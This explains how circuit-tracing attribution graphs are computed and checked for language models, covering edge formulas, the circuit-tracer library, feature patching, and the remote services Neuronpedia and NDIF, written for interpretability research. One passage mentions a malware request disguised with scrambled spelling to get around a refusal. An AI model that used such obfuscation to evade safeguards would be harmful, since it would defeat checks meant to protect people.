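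This only works if all the values come from the same forward pass. The reconstruction depends on the MLP inputs, so combining inputs from one run with outputs from another would give an error term that describes neither run. With a CLT, the error at layer 10 depends on the MLP inputs at all of layers 1 to 10. The attention patterns and denominators have to come from the same run too. An interface that returned the MLP outputs in one request and the attention patterns in another would need to guarantee that both requests used the same model version and computed identical activations.

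The exact match doesn't show that the transcoder is good. If none of a transcoder's features ever fired, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the local replacement model would still match perfectly. But the graph would be nearly useless, because error nodes have no incoming edges and can't be interpreted.

Ameisen and colleagues found a case close to this extreme. The model refused a request for password-stealing malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They think the CLT probably did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. This is a serious weakness, because safety researchers will often want to study this kind of prompt.

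### The edge formula

Suppose a source feature $s$ is active at position $c_s$ and reads from layer $\ell_s$, and a target feature $t$ is active at position $c_t$ and reads from a later layer $\ell_t$. The edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^{\top}\, J_{(c_s,\ell) \to (c_t,\ell_t)}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector it writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The sum is there because a CLT feature writes at several layers. With per-layer transcoders, it has only one term.

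The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian, meaning the matrix of derivatives of the target's input with respect to the MLP output at the source. The derivatives hold the attention patterns, the denominators and all the MLP outputs constant, which is what the stop-gradients do. $J$ therefore describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source to the target. (Ameisen and colleagues define $J$ in the backward direction, so theirs is the transpose of this one. The edges are the same.)

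*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a similar formula but starts the sum one layer later, which would leave out what the source writes to the MLP output at its own layer. This is probably a slip, since the calculations used the standard circuit-tracer library.

Embeddings and error terms have no activation or decoder, so the formula uses their vectors directly. For an output logit, the logit direction replaces the encoder vector.

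Since everything in $J$ is linear, we can write it as a sum over paths:

$$J = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i$$

Each path $p$ goes from the source to the target, one layer at a time. At each layer it either stays in the residual stream, in which case $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix, or passes through an attention head, in which case

$$\pi_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{n_i}\, W_{OV,i}$$

The denominator $n_t$ is the one just before the target's MLP. The denominators are only constant factors here, and Ameisen and colleagues leave them out of this expansion. Any other fixed scaling from the normalization can go into the matrices.

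So the edge from a "Digital" feature to a "say D_" feature at the last position sums the influence along every route through the attention heads and residual connections. It excludes routes through other features, which the graph shows as paths of several edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same distinction between direct influence and effects that pass through intermediate features.

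In practice, one multiplies layer by layer, which handles all of these paths at once without listing them individually. With eight heads per layer, there are about 3.5 billion paths across ten layers, even within a single position.

### A worked example

This example uses a model with two positions and a two-dimensional residual stream. The embeddings are $(1, 0)$ at position 1 and $(0, 1)$ at position 2. Layer 1 has an MLP but no attention.

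At position 1, one layer-1 feature is active. It has activation 2 and decoder vector $(1, 0)$, so the transcoder reconstructs the MLP output as $(2, 0)$. The true output is $(2.2, 0.3)$, which makes the error term $(0.2, 0.3)$. At position 2, the MLP output is zero. After layer 1, the residual stream is

$$x_1 = (1, 0) + (2, 0) + (0.2, 0.3) = (3.2, 0.3), \qquad x_2 = (0, 1)$$

In layer 2, a single attention head at position 2 gives a weight of 0.5 to each position. Its OV matrix swaps the two coordinates, and its normalization denominator is 1. The head adds

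$$0.5 \times (0.3, 3.2) + 0.5 \times (1, 0) = (0.65, 1.6)$$

to the stream at position 2, which becomes $(0.65, 2.6)$. The denominator before the layer-2 MLP is 2, so the MLP's input is $(0.325, 1.3)$. The target is a layer-2 feature at position 2 with encoder vector $(1, 1)$. Its preactivation is therefore $0.325 + 1.3 = 1.625$.

To find the edges with a backward pass, we start from the encoder vector $(1, 1)$ and go back through the same operations. Dividing by the denominator gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the stream at position 2. The attention head carries this back to both positions, multiplying it by 0.5 and swapping the coordinates, which changes nothing here because they are equal. Position 1 receives $(0.25, 0.25)$. Position 2 receives the same amount through the head and also keeps $(0.5, 0.5)$ through the residual connection, for a total of $(0.75, 0.75)$.

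The stop-gradient on the layer-1 MLP keeps these vectors the same all the way back to the embeddings. Each edge is then the dot product of what the source wrote with the vector that arrived there:

| Source | What it wrote | Vector from the backward pass | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-1 feature, position 1 | (2, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| Error term, position 1 | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.125 |
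| Embedding, position 1 | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 |
| Embedding, position 2 | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |

The four edges add up to 1.625, the value from the forward pass, and one backward pass gave them all. The embedding at position 2 has two paths to the target, one through the residual connection (0.5) and one through the attention head (0.25), so its edge is their sum, 0.75.

In a full-sized model, the edges into every feature add up in the same way, apart from any fixed biases. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method in a small simulation, checked this with 8 layers of 96 features each. The largest discrepancy was about $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The simulation has no attention, but frozen attention is linear, so the result should also hold for models with attention.

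### Getting the same edges without a backward pass

A researcher could also evaluate the formula without a backward pass, by injecting the vector a source wrote into the frozen model and running it forward. For the feature in the example, we place $(2, 0)$ at position 1 and set every other source to zero. The head swaps the coordinates and halves them, giving $(0, 1)$ at position 2. Dividing by the denominator gives $(0, 0.5)$, and the dot product with $(1, 1)$ is 0.5, as before. Three more runs give the other edges.

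Adding a second copy of the feature's output, with the other sources left in place, raises the target from 1.625 to 2.125, again a difference of 0.5. In a linear model, the feature's effect per unit of output doesn't depend on the size of the change or on what else is present.

Several papers describe the Jacobian in these forward terms. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes it as the way a change in an MLP output spreads through a fixed computation. Draye and colleagues say they compute it during a forward pass with the nonlinearities frozen. They may mean only that they freeze the nonlinearities during the forward pass and then compute the derivatives with a backward pass. Either reading gives the same edges.

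The third way is to multiply the weights directly:

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{activation}} \times \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{attention}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}}_{\text{denominator}} \times \underbrace{(1,1) \cdot W_{OV}(1,0)}_{=\,1} = 0.5$$

Dunefsky and colleagues computed their edges by working through the backward pass by hand. For the step that traces a feature back through an attention head, they multiplied the feature's encoder vector by the transposed OV matrix and took the dot product of the result with the residual stream at the earlier position.

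For a closed model, the three ways differ a lot in what the owner has to allow:

| Method | Needed in addition to the recorded values | What one run gives |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | Starting from a chosen internal vector, with stop-gradients | All edges into one target |
| Frozen forward pass | Injecting vectors while patterns, denominators and MLP outputs stay fixed | All edges out of one source |
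| Direct multiplication | The OV matrices of all heads | Any edge, with no further runs |

Gradient access is therefore not strictly necessary. An interface with write access could also work, as long as it let the researcher set the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs to their recorded values. Editing only the residual stream would not be enough, because the model would recompute its attention and normalization after each edit. Direct multiplication needs no further runs of the model, but it uses the OV matrices, which are part of the weights, so an owner who wants to keep the weights private is unlikely to share them.

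A single backward pass finds every direct cause of one output, while forward runs would have to test the several hundred possible sources one by one. A complete graph takes roughly the same number of runs either way, since most nodes are both sources and targets. But with backward passes, the researcher can start at "dag", find its strongest causes, and continue only from those. This is hard to do with forward runs, because the researcher doesn't know in advance which sources matter.

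The transcoders also don't need to be on the owner's server. The Jacobian in Ameisen and colleagues' formula is that of the original model, and the transcoders only provide the vectors on either side of it. Hanna and colleagues' library loads the model and its transcoders together, which is convenient for open models, but a researcher could instead send an encoder vector to the owner, get back the resulting vectors at each layer and position, and compute their dot products with the decoder vectors locally. For an eight-token prompt on a model the shape of Gemma 2 2B, each pass would return at most about a megabyte.

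### What goes wrong without these steps

Leaving out the error term in the example lowers the target's preactivation from 1.625 to 1.5. If the feature's threshold were 1.6, the feature would be active in the real model but not in the replacement, and the graph would omit a node that the real model used. Such mistakes build up across layers, which is a large part of why the replacement model without error terms did poorly in the tests described earlier. Using an error term from another run would not fix this. For instance, an error of $(-0.4, 0.1)$ would give a preactivation of 1.425, which is still below the threshold.

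If one left out the error nodes only when drawing the graph, the remaining edges would still be correct, but they would no longer add up to the feature's activation, and readers might mistake the features for a complete explanation.

In many recent models, the denominator is proportional to the length of the vector it divides, so doubling every source also doubles the denominator and leaves the result unchanged. If we don't freeze the denominator, the gradient takes this into account, and the products of each source and its gradient add up to exactly zero.

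If the denominator in the example behaves like this, the edges change from 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.75 to about −0.088, 0.044, −0.044 and 0.088. The feature that supplied nearly a third of the target's activation now seems to have suppressed it slightly. The new edges correctly measure how the target would respond to a small increase in each source, but they don't show how much each source contributed to the target's activation of 1.625.

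Unfrozen attention causes a similar problem. With attention frozen, removing the layer-1 feature lowers the target by 0.5. Suppose removing it also shifted the head's weights to 0.2 on position 1 and 0.8 on position 2. The target would then fall by 0.575, and no path in the graph would account for the extra 0.075.

The MLP outputs also need stop-gradients. Suppose the layer-1 feature gets its whole activation of 2 from the embedding at position 1 and has no threshold to overcome. If the backward pass continued through the feature, the embedding would receive another 0.5 on top of its own 0.25. That 0.5 is already in the graph as the feature's edge, so the total would rise to 2.125. Hanna and Ameisen avoid this double counting by stopping gradients at the feature activations.

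An interface that offered only ordinary gradients of the output would have all of these problems. The owner would have to build the stop-gradients into the service or let researchers place them.

### What the exactness does not cover

The edges are exact for the recorded run. Changing a feature may push other features across their thresholds, make the real MLPs respond differently from the transcoder, and change the denominators. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

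They measured this drift by making the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The match then worsened considerably with each layer. They suspect that the frozen denominators may explain why the effect sizes were so far off.

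*One Nonlinearity Left* seems to find the opposite. For a feature suppressed in the simulation, the cosine similarity between the graph's predictions and the true changes was 0.997 one layer later, 0.80 after two layers and 0.48 after six. Freezing the denominators in the simulated model as well raised the last two figures only to 0.81 and 0.52. The post attributes the mismatch to features crossing their thresholds, as about 20 of the 96 in each layer did.

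However, the two tests measure different things. Ameisen and colleagues let features in the replacement model switch on and off in response to the change, so thresholds alone can't explain their mismatch. The simulated model is built entirely from transcoder features, so its features can't misrepresent a real MLP. Its results suggest that even a perfect transcoder would produce graphs that predict distant effects poorly.

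In their experiments on the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time, keeping the attention patterns fixed, and measured the effect on the other groups. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. As they point out, such a direct effect is nearly guaranteed, because a direct edge is calculated as what the source adds to the target when attention is frozen. The effects further along the path are the real test. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features also suppressed "say DA_", as the graph predicted.

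Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and partly to its indirect influence. They did find an effect when they set the feature to −5 times its original value. This supports the view that the feature matters, as the graph indicates, but such a large change takes the model far from the run the graph describes, so the result can't confirm the size of the edge.

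## The circuit-tracer library on Gemma 2: counting model calls and checking the graph

When Ameisen and colleagues published their method in March 2025, there was no public code for computing their graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the circuit-tracer library with mentorship from Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced its release that May. The library relies on other software to train transcoders and handles the remaining three stages. Its code and default settings are public, so we can count the model calls each stage requires.

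### Supported models and memory

In the documentation for release 0.5.0, Hanna and colleagues list ready-made transcoders for five families of open models. (This release comes from a fork, a separate copy of the project's main repository, so the two may differ in places.)

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
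| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No | Yes |

The library can access a model's internals through either of two packages. The default, TransformerLens, is fast but supports only certain model designs. The alternative, NNsight, is the software behind the remote service mentioned earlier. It works with most open models, including Gemma 3, but is slower, uses more memory and is still experimental. Hanna and colleagues report tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so their paper doesn't cover the two largest models in the table.

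Memory is a problem because the transcoders are often much larger than the model. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 2 2B takes up about 5 gigabytes. Its larger CLT has 2.5 million features, with encoders that take up about 12 gigabytes and decoders that take up about 155. The library therefore keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when it needs them. This works because only active features enter a graph, and very few of the 2.5 million are active on any one prompt.

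With the decoders on disk, the model and its transcoders need about as much GPU memory as the model alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B, which the free GPUs on Google Colab provide, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. To host transcoders, the owner of a closed model would therefore need a lot of disk space but not many extra GPUs.

### One run, step by step

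To build a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the library first runs the model on that prompt with hooks, which are points in the model where outside code can read or replace a value during a run. The library uses the hooks to record the values listed in the previous section, then calculates the feature activations and error terms from those values.

The library then selects the outputs to explain. By default, these are the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95 percent of the probability. The user can also choose the difference between two logits, which helps explain why the model ranked one answer above another.

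Before any backward pass, the library "detaches" the nonlinear parts of the model, which is the programmer's term for applying the stop-gradients described earlier.

Each target needs its own backward pass, but the library runs up to 256 of them together as a batch. In effect, the batch contains one copy of the prompt for each target, and that target's vector is carried backwards through its copy. The library then computes each edge as the dot product of the resulting vector with what the source wrote, as in the formula from the previous section. It stores the edges in an adjacency matrix with a row for every target and a column for every source.

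The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and the size of the matrix grows with the square of that number. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 100 active features per token would have 100,000 active features, and their matrix would take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The library avoids this by limiting a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default.

With such a limit, the order in which features are explored matters. Ameisen and colleagues choose it adaptively. They first run backward passes from the logits, use the resulting edges to estimate which features influenced the logits most, and then run backward passes from those features. The new edges improve the estimate, so they rank the features again and continue until they reach the target number. Meanwhile, they treat unexplored features like error nodes, because they don't yet know what caused those features to activate.

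### Counting the calls

With the default limits, the largest possible graph has 7,500 features and 10 logits as targets:

$$\frac{7{,}500 + 10}{256} \approx 29.3$$

It therefore takes about 30 batched backward passes, plus the forward pass that records the activations. If each position has about 100 active features, a prompt reaches the limit at 75 tokens. Anthropic's largest CLT for Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a prompt there would reach the limit at 32 tokens.

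Each of the thirty calls does the work of up to 256 passes. For a 75-token prompt, the 7,510 passes cover about 560,000 token positions. Carrying a vector back through a model takes about as much compute as running the model forward, or less if the pass skips the MLPs. The model's owner should therefore need no more compute for a full-sized graph than for running the model over 560,000 tokens of text. Recording activations for a billion training tokens would take as much compute as about 1,800 such graphs.

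Smaller batches use less memory but don't reduce the total work. *CodeCircuit* (2026) applied the library to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to judge whether code written by a language model was correct. It allowed up to 8,192 feature nodes and used batches of 64, so a full-sized graph would take 129 backward passes. It also skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, which would severely restrict studies of long conversations or agents.

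The amount of data sent to the researcher depends on where the transcoders are. If the researcher keeps them, the owner has to return, for each target, a vector for every earlier layer and position. For a 75-token prompt on a model the shape of Gemma 2 2B, that is up to 9 megabytes per target, or 67 gigabytes for the whole graph. If the transcoders are on the owner's server, the owner only has to send the finished matrix, which takes less than 300 megabytes. Having the researcher keep the transcoders is practical for a short prompt or a few targets, but not for a full-sized graph.

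### Pruning the matrix

The library prunes the matrix with Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so they add up to 1. In the example from the previous section, the edges into the target were 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.75. Scaling turns them into 0.31, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.46, which are each source's share of the target's input.

Multiplying the shares along a path gives the influence of that path. If the target in the example supplied 40 percent of the input to a logit, the layer-1 feature would have an influence of $0.4 \times 0.31 \approx 0.12$ on the logit through that target. Writing $A$ for the matrix of shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

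$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because every edge leads to a later point in the model, so no path can return to its start.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its probability, and keeps the top nodes that account for 80 percent of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the top edges that account for 98 percent of the total score. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, this pruning typically reduces the number of edges about 500-fold.

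They chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", they compared several node thresholds. The completeness score in the table below is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
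| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the algorithm uses absolute values, it treats two paths as influential even if one raises a token's score and the other lowers it by the same amount, so that they cancel out. This is sensible for finding the parts of a mechanism, but researchers can't tell from a node's influence score whether it helped or hindered the output. They have to look at the signs of the original edges.

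Pruning also affects how one should train the transcoders. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that very sparse transcoders without pruning gave worse graphs than moderately sparse ones with pruning. They suggest training with about five to ten times as many active features as one wants in the final graph.

### Editing features without counting them twice

The steps so far need only read and gradient access, but to check the graph, the researcher also needs write access. In circuit-tracer, an edit consists of a layer, a position, a feature number and a new activation, so (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 to 5. The library returns the new logits and feature activations, so the interface has to allow reading and writing in the same run.

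The obvious way to edit a CLT feature, changing what it writes at every layer while the model runs, counts the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature's decoders write 1 unit to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, for a total of 2 units. Suppose also that in the original model, the MLP at layer 3 produces its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2.

To remove the feature, we subtract 1 unit at layer 2. The MLP at layer 3 then loses the input that activated it, so its output falls from 1 to 0. If we also subtract the feature's second decoder vector, that output falls to −1. The total has dropped by 3 units, although the feature accounted for only 2. Over many layers, the excess could become very large.

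Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the edited MLP outputs in advance from the original run, and hold the MLPs in that range to those values. In the example, both outputs become 0 and the total falls by 2, as it should. After the last layer of the range, the real MLPs respond to the edit normally. The attention patterns stay frozen throughout, as in the graph.

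The drawback is that features inside the range can't pass on the effects of the edit, so the result depends on where the range ends. In the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features act mainly through "say _A" and similar features from layer 13 onwards. If the range extended to the last layers, those later features couldn't change in response, and editing "Analytics" would appear to have little effect. To deal with this, Ameisen and colleagues try several end layers and report the one with the largest effect on the output, which somewhat biases the test in the graph's favour.

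In iterative patching, the researcher recalculates the features within the range after each edit, so a change in one feature can affect the others. This captures indirect effects, but only as the transcoder predicts them, and errors build up with every round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges, although circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default.

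Constrained patching requires an interface that lets the researcher set MLP outputs over a range of layers and freeze the attention patterns. The researcher can calculate all the edits beforehand and send them in one request. If the interface only allowed adding vectors to the residual stream, CLT edits would have the double-counting problem. Editing a single PLT feature would avoid this problem, since the feature writes to only one layer. PLTs could therefore allow simple checks with more limited write access.

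### Swapping Texas for California

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the check on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which takes two steps to complete. (Their results figure words the prompt slightly differently.) The graph for Gemma 2 2B, made with the 2.5-million-feature CLT, contained features for Texas, which suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A second graph, for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, contained features for California.

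They then returned to the Dallas prompt. At the position of "Dallas", they set the Texas features to −4 times their original activations and the California features to 10 times theirs, using constrained patching on layers 16 to 21. They chose this range because it was late enough for all the edited features to have an effect. The edit lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.441 to 0.087 and made "Sacramento" the top prediction, with a probability of 0.303.

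A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of California, so this is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to find the capital. It doesn't confirm the whole graph. For a similar prompt, Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin, and the swap doesn't measure how much such paths contribute. The second most likely token after the edit was "San", with probability 0.112, so the California features may also promote Californian place names in general.

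The edits were also much larger than anything that happens in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues often had to make such large edits too, and say that setting features to zero was frequently not enough to change the output. They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the role that the graph suggests.

Hanna and colleagues also gave the model the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which it normally continued in Spanish. When they held the Spanish features at −2 times their original activations throughout generation, it continued in English. For this kind of test, an interface must reapply the edit at every new token, so write access for a single forward pass would not be enough.

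In an arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues, the graph correctly showed which features handled the last digit, but it was not precise enough to predict the model's new answer when those features were suppressed. Haiku correctly completed "calc: 36+59=" with 95. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

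### How often the graph predicts the effect of an edit

A systematic test is more informative than case studies, which researchers choose themselves. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature to zero in turn and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72. When a feature was removed, its influence also predicted the size of the change in the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

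This suggests that the graphs mostly pick out the right features. But both quantities are absolute values, so the test wouldn't detect an edge with the wrong sign. It also includes pairs of features with direct edges, where frozen attention makes agreement nearly automatic. The correlation for indirect effects alone may well be lower.

The test requires one edited forward run per feature, or hundreds or thousands of runs per prompt. Checking a pruned graph takes far fewer runs, probably a few dozen, because the researcher edits only a handful of supernodes at a few strengths and layer ranges.

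The comparison of whole models described earlier was less encouraging. After the same edit, the local replacement model and the original drifted apart from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tried changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random vector. For their largest CLT, the cosine similarity one layer later was about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the edit and the layer. PLTs did about as well on this measure.

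Reconstruction improved with CLT size, but the largest CLTs matched the original model's responses to edits slightly less well than smaller ones did, so an owner can't count on a larger CLT to produce more faithful graphs.

Another way to test a transcoder, without making a graph, is to compare how it and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* ran this test on six of Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, using the cosine similarity between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Small errors of this kind in each layer would help explain why predictions get worse with distance.

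These results are compatible with the successful case studies, which are easier tests. The case studies edit groups of features together, mainly check whether the effects go in the right direction, and use the layer range with the strongest effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. It makes sense to trust a graph more on short paths than on long ones, and more on which features matter than on how much they matter.

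### If the researcher can't edit the model

A model's owner might grant the access needed to compute a graph but refuse the write access needed for interventions. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs as hypotheses that intervention experiments can test and refine, so the researcher would be left with an untested hypothesis. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph first of all explains the replacement model, and explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it.

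Some of the graph would still be reliable. An edge from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature measures how much information the real attention heads and residual stream carried from one to the other. But the path continues from "Texas" to "Austin" only if the real MLP turns the Texas signal into the output that the transcoder predicts. Every feature along a path adds another such assumption, and without edits the researcher can't test any of them directly.

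Matching outputs can't replace this test, because two models can agree on every token and still compute their answers differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's next token 98.7 percent of the time. This is much higher than the 50 percent for Anthropic's 18-layer model, but Anthropic's prompts were different and probably harder. Neither figure shows how the replacement models arrived at their answers.

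With read access, the researcher could at least vary the prompt. If changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" makes the Texas features disappear and California features appear, the labels are probably right. This still wouldn't show that the model uses those features to choose the capital, because they could be active without affecting the answer. An unchecked graph could suggest which prompts to try and which features to examine, but it would be weak evidence of why a model behaved as it did.

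## Tracing on a remote server: Neuronpedia and the National Deep Inference Facility

A researcher who uses circuit-tracer normally loads the model's weights onto their own GPU. Two public services make this unnecessary, but so far only for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, computes the whole graph and returns it. The National Deep Inference Facility (NDIF), which its developers call the National Deep Inference Fabric, runs experiments that researchers write with its NNsight software.

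### Neuronpedia: requesting a finished graph

Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built circuit-tracer into the site. Lin announced the service in June 2025 in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, when it supported only Gemma 2 2B. Users type a prompt, click a button and get a graph a few seconds later. They can change the generation settings and pruning thresholds, and can also request graphs from their own code through a Python library. Neuronpedia limits each user's requests but raises the limit for researchers who ask. Lindsey and colleagues report that users had generated over 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

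In August, Neuronpedia added steering, its term for editing features and rerunning the model. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) demonstrates it on the Dallas prompt from the previous section. Suppressing the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", and suppressing the "Texas" features made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. This is what one would expect if the model identified the state and named its capital in separate steps, though it is only one prompt. Users can also steer with features that aren't in the graph.

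The graph contains features, labels, activations and edge weights, but not the vectors behind them. A user can see that an error node had a large influence but can't examine the error itself. They also can't read the attention patterns, try a different rule for what to freeze, or recalculate an edge. With an open model this hardly matters, because anyone who doubts a graph can download the model and run the same public code. If the model were closed, the user would have to trust the owner's calculation.

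The choice of models has grown slowly:

| Date | Model added for tracing | Limits or additions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | Steering since August 2025 |
| August 2025 | Qwen3 4B | At launch, prompts of up to 64 tokens and no steering |
| January 2026 | Gemma 3 | Runs on NNsight |
| April 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B | Graphs include nodes for attention |

The January entry comes from *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), and the April entry comes from *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). Researchers who need another model can compute a graph elsewhere and upload it in Neuronpedia's format, as Goodfire did for GPT-2 small.

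### NNsight: sending a program to the model

NDIF gives researchers much more freedom. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the user gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one MLP to 10 at the last position. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The experiment takes three lines of Python, and adding `remote=True` to one of them makes it run on NDIF's servers instead of the user's machine.

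Those lines don't run immediately. NNsight first turns them into the graph of operations described earlier, which its developers call an intervention graph. The formal definition starts from the model's own computation, which is a graph of values $V$ and operations $A$. The user's code adds its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$, and two sets of edges join the two graphs:

$$\text{getters} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters} \subseteq V' \times A$$

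In the example, a setter passes the edited neurons to the rest of the MLP, and a getter collects the model's output.

The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit can't depend on anything the model computes after the edit. A user can change layer 5 and then read layer 10 in one run, but using the value at layer 10 to decide the change at layer 5 takes two runs. NNsight can put several runs into one session, which the server receives as a single request, and later runs can use values from earlier ones without those values being sent back to the user. Constrained patching, the method for editing CLT features without counting them twice, would suit a session well, because the first run would record the MLP outputs and the second would hold them at their edited values.

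Users can catch some mistakes before sending anything. Their computer needs only a "meta" version of the model, which has the names and shapes of all the parts but no weights. NNsight can run the experiment on this version with placeholder tensors that have a shape and a number format but contain no data. This reveals, for example, that a vector is the wrong length to insert where the user wants it, but not that the user has edited the wrong feature or forgotten a stop-gradient.

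To run the experiment, the server attaches hooks to the parts of the model that the user's graph refers to, and carries out the user's operations as the computation reaches each part. It discards intermediate values once no remaining operation uses them. Afterwards it removes the hooks, so the model is unchanged for the next user.

NNsight also handles backward passes. To find the edges into a feature, the user would compute the dot product of the feature's encoder vector and the MLP's input, then request the gradient of that product. Users can also overwrite gradients during the pass. One of the paper's examples sets the gradient at one layer to zero, as a stop-gradient does. Circuit-tracer can compute its graphs through NNsight, so NNsight evidently supports every operation that tracing needs.

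### How users share one copy

NDIF keeps each model loaded and lets many users take turns with the same copy. For large models such as Llama 3.1 405B, it splits the weights across many GPUs. Each GPU receives the whole intervention graph, and the server reassembles any values split across GPUs that the user's operations need. Users can therefore write code as if the model were on one machine.

Sharing a model is safe partly because users send a description of operations instead of arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a system Anthropic built to give its own researchers remote access to the internals of large models. Garçon lets users run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. That is affordable inside a company whose employees trust one another, but it would be expensive for a public service.

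In the paper's design, users wait in a queue, and the server runs a separate forward pass for each one. The developers planned to add batching later, so that one pass could process several users' prompts. They tested the queue with 1 to 100 simulated users, each of whom sent Llama 3.1 8B a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of one layer. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

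Circuit tracing would put far more strain on such a queue. The 7,510 backward passes for a full-sized graph of a 75-token prompt cover about 560,000 token positions, more than 20,000 times as many as the largest request in that test. The wait would grow by a smaller factor, because GPUs process large batches more efficiently, but one user's graph could delay everyone else's requests. A tracing service would need to break graphs into smaller jobs or set aside a copy of the model for tracing.

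### Performance tests

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a dedicated machine with four H100 GPUs. They timed activation patching, in which one copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, for a batch of 32 examples. All times are in seconds:

| Model | Dedicated machine: loading | Dedicated machine: running | NDIF: setup | NDIF: running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
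| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| OPT 13B | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

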